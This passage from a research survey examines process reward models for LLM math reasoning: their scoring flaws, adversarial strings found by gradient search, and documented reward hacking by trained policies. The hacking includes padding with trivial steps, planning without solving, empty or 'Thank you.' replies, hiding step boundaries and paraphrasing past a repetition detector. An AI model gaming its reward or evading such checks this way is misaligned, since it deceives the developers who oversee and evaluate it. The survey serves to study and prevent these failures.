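Rewording by GPT-4o changed the great majority of scores by less than 0.1. However, those rewordings weren't optimised to score well. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against a smaller Skywork PRM, rewording that policy's solutions lowered their scores. Reward models for finished responses can be much more fragile. *reWordBench* (2025) found that leading ones did far worse after changes that shouldn't affect the ranking, in many cases worse than chance.

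The results for unrelated questions are harder to interpret. One example pairs a question about the length of a rope with a solution about a man's walk to work. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork-7B reliably penalises such mismatches, with a typical drop of about 0.8, while Qwen-7B largely misses them. Yet their averages show a smaller drop for Skywork-7B than for Qwen-7B. At most a fifth of Skywork-7B's scores can have fallen by 0.7 or more, given the reported standard deviation of 0.25. Qwen-7B often leaves a mismatched solution with most of its score according to both the written description and the averages, but the two conflict on whether Skywork-7B does better.

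Qwen-7B's scores do depend on the question. They fell by 0.85 on average when the numbers in the question no longer matched those in the solution, but by only 0.07 when there was no question. The model seems to be much better at detecting that a solution conflicts with the question than that it is unrelated to it.

Adding false assumptions to solutions lowered Qwen-7B's score by nearly 1 in many cases and hardly at all in others. In one example, GPT-4o added the assumption that two numbers in a remainder problem are both greater than 20. Skywork-7B's score fell by only 0.15 on average, which may be partly because of what the PRM is trained to predict. If no later step uses the assumption, the answer stays correct, so an accurate prediction of success would change little.

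Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent text rather than verify reasoning. That is too strong for Qwen-7B, whose scores changed sharply in response to altered numbers and most false assumptions. The results better support the narrower claim that both PRMs have serious but different gaps.

### Errors by type

To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert eight kinds of flaw into correct solutions from PRM800K. Volunteers checked a tenth of the data and judged over 92% of those changes correct. The benchmark's score combines performance on sound and flawed steps, and random guessing gets 50.

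| Inserted flaw | Average of 14 open PRMs | Best open PRM (Qwen, 72 billion parameters) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 50.5 | 50.4 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 52.9 | 58.8 | 81.7 |
| Missing condition | 54.4 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| Rule that doesn't apply here | 56.3 | 72.2 | 81.3 |
| Contradiction between steps | 58.1 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| Subtly altered statement | 59.5 | 71.2 | 82.1 |
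| False statement | 61.5 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| False statement made confidently | 64.2 | 78.6 | 86.1 |

PRMs were worst at detecting steps that add nothing. This is partly a matter of definition, because a redundant step can be true, as the −4 line was. The best PRM was much better at detecting false statements than missing conditions, perhaps because a missing condition leaves no false line to detect.

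Some of the low scores are due to PRMs accepting flawed steps. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of sound steps but also 78.8% of flawed ones (its false-positive rate). An 8-billion-parameter PRM from RLHFlow had a false-positive rate of 87%. Several PRMs also missed more errors near the start of a solution, where beam search first discards candidates.

In one of Song, Su and colleagues' examples, the solution needs the product of two squared sines but instead uses a formula for the sum of two sines, and then evaluates that sum incorrectly. This takes six steps, which the Math-Shepherd PRM scored at 0.72 to 0.79, only slightly below the 0.77 to 0.88 it gave the sound steps before them.

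*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divided errors into 20 types and also found that process reward models handle redundancy poorly. Qwen-7B scored 51.6 when a solution broke the problem into unnecessary subproblems, compared with 67.4 when a solution introduced a new mistake while trying to correct another. It scored only 55.8 when a solution changed the problem's meaning while restating it. Such an error can be hard to notice later, because every following step may be valid for the altered problem.

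Both benchmarks use flaws that GPT-4o inserted on request. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to detect, because they are plausible enough for the policy to generate unprompted.

### Searching for text that raises the score

In their second test, Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that raise a PRM's scores for flawed solutions without correcting them. They guided the search with the PRM's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input affect the score, and ran it on eight solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME.

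The average score from Skywork-1.5B, the smaller version of Skywork-7B, rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same string also raised the average for eight solutions to 2025 AIME problems from 0.31 to 0.92, so its effect wasn't limited to the first eight. Scores from Skywork-7B rose only from 0.29 to 0.35. Qwen-7B's score for the flawed solutions fell from 0.66 without a string to 0.44 with the best 100-token string the search found.

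The two Skywork PRMs have the same kind of target, and the strings went in the same place for both, so size is a plausible reason for the difference between them. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models were more robust. But the Skywork comparison covers only one pair of PRMs and a handful of solutions.

For Qwen-7B, Tiwari and colleagues suggest that scoring a solution by its weakest step prevents inflated scores. If a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, adding an ending that scores 0.95 leaves the minimum at 0.3 but raises the last step's score from 0.3 to 0.95.

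This is why Tiwari and colleagues put Qwen-7B's strings between the question and the solution, where they could influence every step. The minimum rule doesn't guarantee protection there, because a string could still raise the weakest step's score without pushing another step's score below it, though this is harder than raising a single score.

The experiment can't show how much the minimum rule helped. Qwen-7B differs from the Skywork PRMs in training target and training data, as well as in the rule and the position of the string. The search may also have been too weak, since it found no string that even preserved Qwen-7B's original 0.66. A cleaner test would score each PRM under both rules, with the string in the same place.

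These strings are a worst case because the search that found them can use any tokens, whereas a beam search only scores text that the policy is reasonably likely to generate.

### Correcting features inside the scorer

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, look inside the PRM for the causes of overrating. In one of their examples, a step requires x to satisfy 5 ≤ x ≤ −5, which is impossible, and the PRM gives the step 0.973. They find high-scored wrong steps in 49.5% of their error cases, but don't state what score counts as high.

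Their explanation is that labels used to train PRMs favour certain features unrelated to correctness, such as step length or stock phrases. The PRM then learns to reward those features along with sound reasoning. To find them, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, with a penalty that discourages using many at once. If h is the PRM's internal activity at some point in the text, the autoencoder computes

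$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b),\qquad \hat h=W_d z,$$

where z lists the strength of each feature, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The training data covered 18,000 solutions with over 190,000 steps.

Song, Song and colleagues then labelled steps from beam searches as either wrong but high-scored, or anything else. They kept the features whose average strength differed clearly between the two groups (a t-statistic above 4 in either direction). Finally, they replaced the PRM's score with

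$$R_{\text{adjusted}}(x)=\sum_z P(z)\,R(x;z),$$

where R(x; z) is the score the PRM gives prefix x when they set the suspect feature to strength z, and P(z) is how common that strength is across all steps. Suppose a stock phrase switches on a feature that is active in 20% of steps, and a step scores 0.90 with the feature on and 0.60 with it off. Its adjusted score is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.66, whether or not it contains the phrase.

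They tested the correction with two PRMs, Math-Shepherd and Qwen-7B, and three policies with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using a beam search that keeps four prefixes. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Accuracy improved for all twelve combinations of PRM, policy and benchmark, by 2.0 to 3.6 points on MATH and 0.3 to 2.9 on GSM8K.

The correction lowered the scores of high-scored wrong steps by only about 0.04 on average and hardly changed the rest. The same procedure with randomly chosen features did almost nothing. A reduction of 0.04 would leave the impossible inequality above 0.9. Small changes can still affect which candidate is chosen when scores are close, and some steps' scores fell much further. In one search, the score of a step that treated a triangle's area as its perimeter dropped from 0.81 to 0.62, and the search then reached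 the right answer.

But the selected features may not be stylistic. The comparison group includes all the correct steps, so a feature could stand out because it occurs in a difficult type of problem or reflects the mistake itself. Adjusting such a feature might improve accuracy, but it wouldn't support the explanation about biased labels.

The results also don't show whether the correction helps more as search gets stronger. Average MATH accuracy was 57.3% without the correction and 60.2% with it, whether the beam held two prefixes or four, so these searches may never have been strong enough to cause over-optimisation.

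### Comparing the patterns

The examples in this table are invented. All except the one about a train refer to the fraction problem, whose answer is 14. "Measured" means researchers tested the pattern on many solutions, and "anecdotal" means the evidence comes from single cases or is indirect.

| Pattern | Example | Do PRMs overrate it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent but invalid step | "Since 2/5 is in lowest terms, the numerator must be 2." | Often, depending on the PRM and the error | Measured |
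| Reasoning unrelated to the question | "At 60 miles an hour, the train needs 3 hours to cover 180 miles." | Qwen-7B often does; results for Skywork-7B conflict | Measured |
| Restatement | "We need the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5." | They detect redundancy little better than chance | Measured for detection, anecdotal for search preferring it |
| Length | "Now, in order to isolate x, we take 5x = 6x − 14 and subtract 5x from both of its sides." | Not because of wordier phrasing alone | Measured for extra words, not for extra steps |
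| Familiar solution template | "Cross-multiply, collect like terms and simplify to get x = 7." | Possibly | Anecdotal |

The anecdote about restatement comes from Zhou and colleagues, who reported a tangent-line search that ended with text still saying the answer would follow. A preference for empty text could be a serious problem, but nobody has yet counted how often a PRM-guided search selects a restatement over a useful step.

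In PRM-BiasBench, GPT-4o made the steps wordier without adding new ones. Adding steps could have a different effect, depending on the aggregation rule. For example, summing positive step scores favours solutions with more steps.

The evidence that PRMs overrate familiar templates is the weakest. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) measures how similarly a reference model processes different solutions. Solutions that PRMs had selected in mathematics and in programming had a similarity of 31.0, compared with 26.8 for unselected ones, but correct solutions may have more in common with each other. The paper also shows a response that rethinks its reasoning getting a higher score, but that response's answer was correct. To show that PRMs overrate templates, researchers would need to compare the scores of wrong solutions that follow a familiar template with those of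 equally wrong ones that don't.

### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts resistance

Search and training change the text that a scorer scores, while the text in a benchmark stays fixed. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warn against relying on benchmark accuracy.

There is little direct evidence about PRMs. Song, Su and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of seven PRMs with their accuracy at choosing the best of eight solutions, and found a rank correlation of −0.05. Math-Shepherd had the lowest benchmark score, 47.0, and Qwen-7B the highest, 65.5, but their accuracies were similar, at 74.3% and 73.4%.

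This test could easily have missed a real relationship. The seven PRMs' selection accuracies were within 2.4 points of each other, and with so few PRMs, correlations of 0.3 in either direction can easily occur by chance. Choosing among eight solutions is also only mild optimisation. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which tests reward models for finished responses, did find that benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-N performance well. For reinforcement learning, it describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient.

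The three PRMs that Tiwari and colleagues attacked with optimised strings also appear in *PRMBench*. Skywork-1.5B scored 61.1 there, Skywork-7B 65.1 and Qwen-7B 65.5 (although another of the benchmark's tables lists Skywork-7B at only 36.2). The PRMs with higher main scores were also more resistant to the strings, but three PRMs are too few to establish a pattern. Skywork-1.5B was only four points behind Skywork-7B and above the average of 57.7 for open PRMs, so its benchmark score was little indication that a short string could raise its reward for flawed solutions to 0.95. Tiwari and colleagues recommend that developers also stress-test a PRM by training a policy against it before they deploy it.

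## How a trained policy exploits step-level rewards

When a search picks bad reasoning because of a scoring error, the policy stays the same for the next problem. In training, each response that scores highly because of an error makes the policy more likely to write similar responses, including on other problems. A flaw that first appears by accident can therefore end up in almost everything the policy writes.

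### How a rare exploit becomes common

Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a pattern that the scorer overrates. A best-of-16 search would encounter it on only 1.6% of problems. A training update on 512 responses would include it about 40% of the time, and the update's effect lasts. If each update raises the odds of the pattern by 20% on average, about 4% of responses contain it after 20 updates, half after 38, and 90% after 50. A developer who reads a few samples early on would probably see nothing wrong, so the later rise would look sudden.

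GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same question, can reinforce very small differences in score. If seven of eight responses get the same score and the eighth scores higher, its normalised score is √7, or about 2.6, however small its lead. GRPO therefore rewards a lead of 0.01 from a stock phrase as strongly as a lead of 0.5 from better reasoning.

Training also moves the policy towards text that was rare in the scorer's training data. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that superficial features can dominate the score on such text.

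### Ten trivial steps against three useful ones

In the usual form of reinforcement learning with a PRM, each step gets credit for its own score plus the scores of all later steps, so the whole response is worth the sum of its step scores. The table uses invented scores to compare three responses to the fraction problem under this rule and two others.

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Last score | Minimum |
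|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three useful lines, ending in x = 14 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.95 | 2.70 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Ten true but trivial lines, such as "The numerator is a number" | 0.96 each | 9.60 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| One line: "Let's solve this carefully" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When the step scores are summed, the ten trivial lines get a much higher total, and twenty would get a higher one still. This can happen even if the PRM makes no mistakes, because a PRM that measures correctness should give true lines high scores whether or not they help.

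Scoring a response by its last step or by its lowest-scoring step doesn't reward extra lines, but under both methods the highest-scoring response is one that attempts nothing. A policy's learned behaviour therefore depends on how developers combine the step scores, as well as on the scorer's errors.

### Padding

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed a policy that padded its solutions. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and each step earned up to 1 more point from a PRM.

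With the answer reward alone, accuracy on MATH rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the PRM's scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first pass through the training data and fell further in later passes. Adding an outcome reward model instead gave the same 30.6% as the answer reward alone, so the use of a learned reward doesn't by itself explain the damage.

One example question asks for the tenth term of a sequence. The trained policy's response opens with "Understand pattern.", which the PRM scored at 0.98. Its fifth step is "Solve.", which scored 0.93, although the response has not solved anything by then. Much later, each step is a single word or an emoji. The total reward is 146.42. A correct answer adds at most 5 points and each step at most 1, so the response must have more than 140 steps.

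The PRM's labels probably explain the high scores at the start. They were hard labels from eight continuations, as in Math-Shepherd, so if the solver succeeds half the time, a line that contributes nothing would get the label "correct" 99.6% of the time.

The later steps have a different explanation. The PRM gave them low scores, 0.20 for the emoji and 0.12 and 0.13 for the words "ready" and "nothing", but even a low positive score increases the sum. About 40 steps scored at 0.12 add as much to the sum as a correct answer. Gao, Xu and colleagues confirmed the incentive by inserting nonsense and repeated steps into correct solutions, which raised the total reward.

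They also tried normalising the step scores, as DeepSeekMath does. This delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five.

### Planning without solving

A more accurate PRM and negative scores for wrong steps don't remove the problem. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K's human labels. Its F1 score for finding the first wrong step in ProcessBench was 57.5, against 56.5 for the best earlier PRM in their comparison. When they summed its scores to train a policy, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the policy's average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. Training collapsed at the same point when they added an answer checker's reward on a tenth of the problems.

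In one nine-step response from their training runs, for example, the policy plans the solution in the first three steps and carries it out, with mistakes, in the other six.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Credit under the sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |

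The PRM's scores look sensible, with negative numbers for the wrong steps. But summing them gives the first planning step a credit of 2.54, far more than the PRM's score for any single step. The sound fourth step gets negative credit because of the mistakes after it. An update based on these credits makes planning more likely and every attempt to solve the problem less likely.

The policy learned to plan a solution and stop before computing it. Asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which is 12, it wrote seven steps, each with a heading, about which identities to use. In the last step, it explained that adding the results would give the final value, but it never gave a number.

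### Responses with one step or none

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a rule based on the lowest step score, and training remained stable for much longer. Around update 270, though, the PRM's reward kept rising while accuracy dropped sharply. The policy had begun to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. This happened in every experiment where the PRM was the only source of reward.

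Tiwari and colleagues saw a similar collapse with Qwen-7B as the PRM, again using the lowest step score. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 2024 AIME problems, with the PRM's score as the only reward. Within 100 updates, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy responded to every problem with the same single sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

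Qwen-7B was the PRM that had resisted the optimised strings. That attack left the flawed solution in place, so the solution's weakest step still kept the score low, but a policy in training can omit the solution altogether.

Cheng and colleagues attribute this hacking to the fact that such PRMs score each step from only the question and the text so far, with no information about whether anything will follow. "Let's solve this step by step" is harmless as an opening and bad only if it is the entire response. They consider this kind of hacking inevitable when a PRM of the current design provides the only reward.

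*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) suggests that the labels matter too. The researchers trained policies with two PRMs, one trained on human step labels and one trained without them. Policies hacked both, but took much longer to hack the unsupervised PRM. The researchers then trained a third PRM with ordinary supervision on PRM800K's solutions, but with step labels from the unsupervised PRM. With this PRM as the reward, the policy no longer learned to output empty or nonsensical text. Changing the labels therefore prevented, or at least postponed, a failure that Cheng and colleagues attribute to the design. Developers could also require a final answer before giving any reward, though a policy could satisfy that rule by guessing.

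A policy can exploit the way developers divide text into steps. Cheng and colleagues started a new step at each blank line. In one version of their method, they subtracted the other responses' average step reward once for every step. Suppose two responses each have a total reward of 0.9, and that average is 0.2. The subtraction leaves 0.7 for a one-step response and −1.1 for a ten-step response. The policy learned to leave out blank lines, so the PRM treated the whole solution as a single step.

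In one example, a triangle has two sides of 34 and a base of 32, and the question asks for the median to the base, which is 30. The policy wrote a long solution that assumed a right angle the triangle does not have and answered √545, about 23.3. Because the solution had no blank lines to separate its steps, the PRM could give only one score to the whole argument instead of scoring each step.

### Elaborate wrong reasoning

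Skywork-1.5B led to a different kind of hacking that is much harder to spot. Tiwari and colleagues used its score for the last step as the reward, with the same policy and problems as before. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 (above 0.9 according to their summary), while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate responses that looked like mathematics, but the reasoning was wrong.

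To find out what had earned the reward, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems while keeping the mathematics the same. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained policy, and 0.472 for the reworded solutions. They attribute the part of the gain that disappeared to style:

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%.$$

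This percentage is a rough estimate. Rewording might also lower the scores of the untrained policy's solutions, in which case some of the drop would not be due to training. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning either, because rewording leaves the order of the argument and its false claims in place, and the PRM may have overrated those as well.

The low accuracy is weaker evidence of hacking than it looks, because a general model with 1.5 billion parameters could hardly have scored much higher. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so 3 to 4% is about one problem. Cheng and colleagues tested a model of the same size that specialises in mathematics. It solved 13.3% of the 2024 AIME problems before further training and 10.0% after they trained it with an answer checker as the only reward. Tiwari and colleagues' policy might therefore have had single-digit accuracy even with a perfect scorer.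 The reward is better evidence that the policy exploited the PRM, because it climbed above 0.8 for solutions that were nearly all wrong.

### PUM without an answer checker

Zhou and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a larger policy that had room to improve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PUM, PQM or a PRM as the only reward. For comparison, they also trained it with GRPO and an answer checker. The table shows the percentage of problems each trained policy solved, with an average weighted by the number of problems in each set.

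| Reward | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Minerva Math | AIME 2024–2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker only | 76.6 | 52.5 | 29.0 | 16.7 | 55.2 |
| PRM only | 69.8 | 57.5 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 47.9 |
| PQM only | 70.0 | 57.5 | 20.2 | 13.3 | 48.8 |
| PUM only | 80.2 | 65.0 | 26.1 | 20.0 | 57.2 |

With the PRM and PQM, accuracy improved at first and then collapsed. The policy had learned to write longer responses that scored well while it solved fewer problems. With PUM, training stayed stable.

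With roughly 900 test problems, PUM's leads of 8.4 points over PQM and 9.3 over the PRM are too large to be explained by chance in which problems were chosen, although repeating the training could change them. Its 2.0-point lead over the answer checker could easily be chance, but even matching the checker without seeing any answers during this training would be a good result.

Zhou and colleagues computed rewards differently for each of the three scorers. For the PRM, they subtracted 0.5 from each step's score, so any step that scored above 0.5 became more likely, whether or not it was useful. For PUM, they split each response into at most eight segments and rewarded each segment by how much it raised the score, so a segment that only restates the problem should earn almost nothing.

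But Zhou and colleagues also used differences between PQM's scores as rewards, and that run collapsed, so taking differences can't by itself explain why PUM's run was stable.

The scorers' training targets plausibly explain this. PQM learns to raise its score after every correct step, even a pointless one, whereas PUM's training usually treats a step that doesn't help the students as a tie. PUM's length-matched comparisons may also have helped. Reward size could matter too. Zhou and colleagues multiplied both scorers' differences by 0.5 without first putting them on a common scale, so the two policies may have trained under rewards of quite different sizes.

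PUM scores were especially useful where an answer checker provides little training signal. Zhou and colleagues collected 5,700 problems that the starting policy had failed in all 16 attempts. After 20 updates on these problems, training with PUM alone led GRPO with the answer checker by about 21 percentage points. GRPO took around 5.4 times as many further updates to approach that level.

These results don't show that PUM is immune to hacking. The 4,096-token cap on responses limited padding. A longer run might also turn out differently, since Cheng and colleagues' policy also looked stable for 200 updates before it began to write "Thank you."

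### Why DeepSeek abandoned process rewards

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the best-known decision against PRMs after trying them early in the development of its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons DeepSeek gave. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also wrote that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained, which complicates the training pipeline.

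DeepSeek has kept to this position, explaining in the revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks, for either steps or outcomes, because such models are prone to hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. It instead rewarded correct answers, as checked by a program, and the required format. R1-Zero, the version trained only by reinforcement learning, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME over 10,400 updates.

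DeepSeek used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, where no program can check the answer. It introduced its preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final training stage, because it had found that more updates with them could lead to reward hacking.

DeepSeek trained a strong reasoning model without a PRM, but that doesn't show how a PRM would have performed in the same run. Gao, Xu and colleagues note that developers did use learned reward models in reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek's earlier DeepSeekMath.

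In most published runs where a PRM was the only reward, the policy eventually hacked it. PUM's run is an exception over the period that Zhou and colleagues tested. A run can also produce a good policy before the hacking starts. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the PRM alone, their best checkpoint averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for the answer checker alone. But they needed known answers to choose that checkpoint, because the PRM's reward was still rising when accuracy fell.

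### How developers notice the hacking

The clearest sign that a policy is exploiting step-level rewards is a learned score that rises while checked accuracy falls. Cheng and colleagues used this sign to find the failure at update 270. They ran an answer checker on the policy's responses throughout training and recorded the results without using them as a reward.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports the same divergence for a policy that acts over many steps, so the pattern isn't confined to written mathematics. The PRM's scores on validation data kept improving while the policy's success rate peaked and then declined. Held-out tasks would normally reveal overfitting, but they don't help if the same flawed scorer rates them, so the policy has to be checked with a measure that is independent of the scorer.

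A small decline is also hard to separate from noise. When accuracy is near 50%, a test on 500 different problems has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The collapses described above were far larger, but a loss of only two or three points to hacking could easily go unnoticed. The recorded cases are therefore probably more blatant than the typical case.

Developers can also monitor response length, but it is an ambiguous sign of reward hacking. Responses grew longer in Gao, Xu and colleagues' experiment but shrank almost to nothing in the runs that ended with "Thank you." R1-Zero's responses also grew steadily longer while its accuracy rose, so developers can't use length to tell padding from useful work.

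An answer checker is not a complete safeguard either. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the PRM's rewards and combined them with the checker's. At update 361, long and very repetitive responses began to appear among those the checker marked correct, and by update 365 training had collapsed. When the researchers withheld rewards from responses that a repetition detector flagged, the policy repeated itself in near-synonyms, which the detector missed.

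An essay, a research plan or an open-ended proof may have no answer to check. Anyone who reads a few samples will notice "Thank you." and rows of emoji, but detecting elaborate wrong reasoning of the kind that Skywork-1.5B rewarded takes an expert who follows every step. Developers can reword responses and see whether their scores fall, as Tiwari and colleagues did, but this finds only hacking that depends on style. Mixing in some problems with known answers helps if the policy cheats on those as well. A policy that reasons honestly where a program checks the answer and pads its work elsewhere would go undetected.

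Rewarding the visible reasoning can also make it less informative to people or programs that monitor it for bad intentions, because the policy learns to write whatever scores well.

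## Reward rules that limit exploitation during training

Developers can make a flawed scorer harder to exploit without retraining it by changing how they turn its scores into rewards. Several rules remove the reward for padding, but most of them leave an incentive to write very little. Developers counter this by also rewarding correct final answers.

### One solution under five rules

The table applies five rules to an invented solution of the fraction problem. Steps 2 and 4 are padding. Clip uses a threshold of 0.85, and the difference rule starts from 0.50, the score for the problem before any steps are written. The totals leave out any points for a correct answer.

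| Step | Sum (the PRM's score) | Clip | Delta | Minimum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The numerator is x and the denominator is 3x − 7." | 0.90 | 0 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2. "Fractions like this come up often." | 0.96 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 3. "So 5x = 2(3x − 7)." | 0.80 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 4. "Let's keep going carefully." | 0.95 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 5. "This gives 5x = 6x − 14." | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.25 |
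| 6. "So x = 14." | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| **Total** | 5.23 | −0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| **Total without steps 2 and 4** | 3.32 | −0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| **Total for one line, "Let's solve this carefully," scored 0.99** | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

The two padding lines add 1.91 points under the sum. They add nothing under the other four rules, as long as the other steps' scores stay the same. But under Clip, the minimum and the difference rule, the single line that attempts nothing gets a higher total than the full solution.

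A reward rule can give padding a lot of credit even when the total reward is harmless, because a step's credit usually includes only its own reward and later ones.

### Clip and Delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed Clip and Delta after one of their policies had filled its solutions with one-word steps and emoji. If r_k is the PRM's score for step k and η is a threshold, the reward under Clip is

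$$\min(r_k-\eta,\;0).$$

A step that scores above the threshold earns nothing, and a step below it loses the shortfall, so no solution can gain by getting longer. Padding that scores above the threshold still loses nothing, however, and a short response has fewer chances to lose points. The steps of the full solution in the table lose 0.20 points in total. With 5 points for a correct answer, as in these experiments, that solution is worth attempting only if the policy gets it right more than 4% of the time, since 5 × 0.04 = 0.20.

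Simpler corrections don't remove the incentive to pad. Dividing the sum by the number of steps gives the mean, but the padding in the table still raises it from 0.83 to 0.87. Gao, Xu and colleagues tested this rule and another that subtracts a penalty for each step. Under both, repeating the last sentence of a solution enough times raised its total above the original's.

Delta subtracts the score of the next step. For a solution with K steps, the rewards are

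$$r_k-r_{k+1}\ \ (k<K-1),\qquad r_{K-1}\ \ (k=K-1),\qquad 0\ \ (k=K).$$

The last step gets no reward from the PRM because the answer checker already checks how the solution ends. The PRM rewards add up to r₁ however long the solution is, because every score except the first cancels.

This limit on the total does not stop padding from earning high credit. For each step k before the last, the rewards from that step onwards add up to r_k, so the step's credit is its own score. In the example, the credits are 0.90, 0.96, 0.80, 0.95, 0.70 and 0, so the two padding lines get the most and the step that finishes the solution gets none. The total stays fixed because step 3's reward includes a deduction for step 4's high score, but step 4's credit excludes that deduction because it counts only rewards from step 4 onwards.

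Applying Clip first removes this problem. Clipped scores are never above zero, so a padding line gets no more credit than finishing does. This may be why the combination had the highest greedy accuracy when Gao, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of MATH test problems the model solved with greedy decoding, where it always chooses the most likely next token, and with random sampling.

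| Reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Answer checker | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Answer checker and PRM with Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Answer checker and PRM with Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Answer checker and PRM with both | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Both rules prevented the collapse that the unmodified PRM scores had caused. The benefit over using the answer checker alone was much smaller. Across six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the combined rule improved MATH accuracy by an average of 0.4 points with greedy decoding and 1.2 points with sampling. All six models improved with sampling, so that gain is probably real. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose by only about 0.1 points, so the PRM seems to have made the policies more consistent without enabling them to solve many new problems.

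### PURE and the lowest step score

PURE is the method that Cheng and colleagues developed after finding that summed PRM scores taught a policy to plan without solving. They noticed that developers often judge a finished solution by its lowest step score when choosing among samples, but add the scores up in training. PURE uses the minimum in training too. If w is the lowest-scored step, the credit for step t is

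$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w.\end{cases}$$

The steps up to and including the lowest-scoring one each receive its score as credit, because they led to it. Later steps receive no credit, because they can't change the minimum. Credit also stays within the range of a single step's score, whereas it grows with the number of steps when scores are summed.

In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth approximation. They multiply each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

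$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i.$$

As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step takes all the weight and the sum of the new rewards becomes the exact minimum. At T = 0.1, the value they used, the sum is a weighted average, so padding can still raise it. The solution in the table would get 0.77 with its two padding lines and 0.75 without them. Adding fifty padding lines that each score 0.96 would raise the 0.75 to 0.90.

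A lower temperature would reduce that incentive, but it did not improve accuracy in their tests. After 230 updates, T = 0.1 averaged 45.6% on five benchmarks, while 0.01 and 1.0 both averaged 42.8%. Most of the gap between 0.1 and 0.01 comes from four problems on the two smallest benchmarks, so the gap is weak evidence against the lower temperature.

In their main experiments, Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 MATH problems. The answer-checker runs used the answers to all the problems, and the combined runs used the answers to a random tenth. The accuracies are averages over the five benchmarks, each from the best saved version of the policy.

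| Starting model | Before training | PRM only | Answer checker only | PRM and answers to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The combination was best for all three models, although it used a tenth as many answers as the checker alone. Runs with the PRM needed about 30% as many updates to match the checker-trained policy's accuracy on MATH-500. The 5.0-point lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less impressive than it appears, because 4.5 points come from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. The combined policy solved 33 of them and the checker-trained policy solved 24. The leads of 3.8 and 2.7 points for the other two models depend less on that set.

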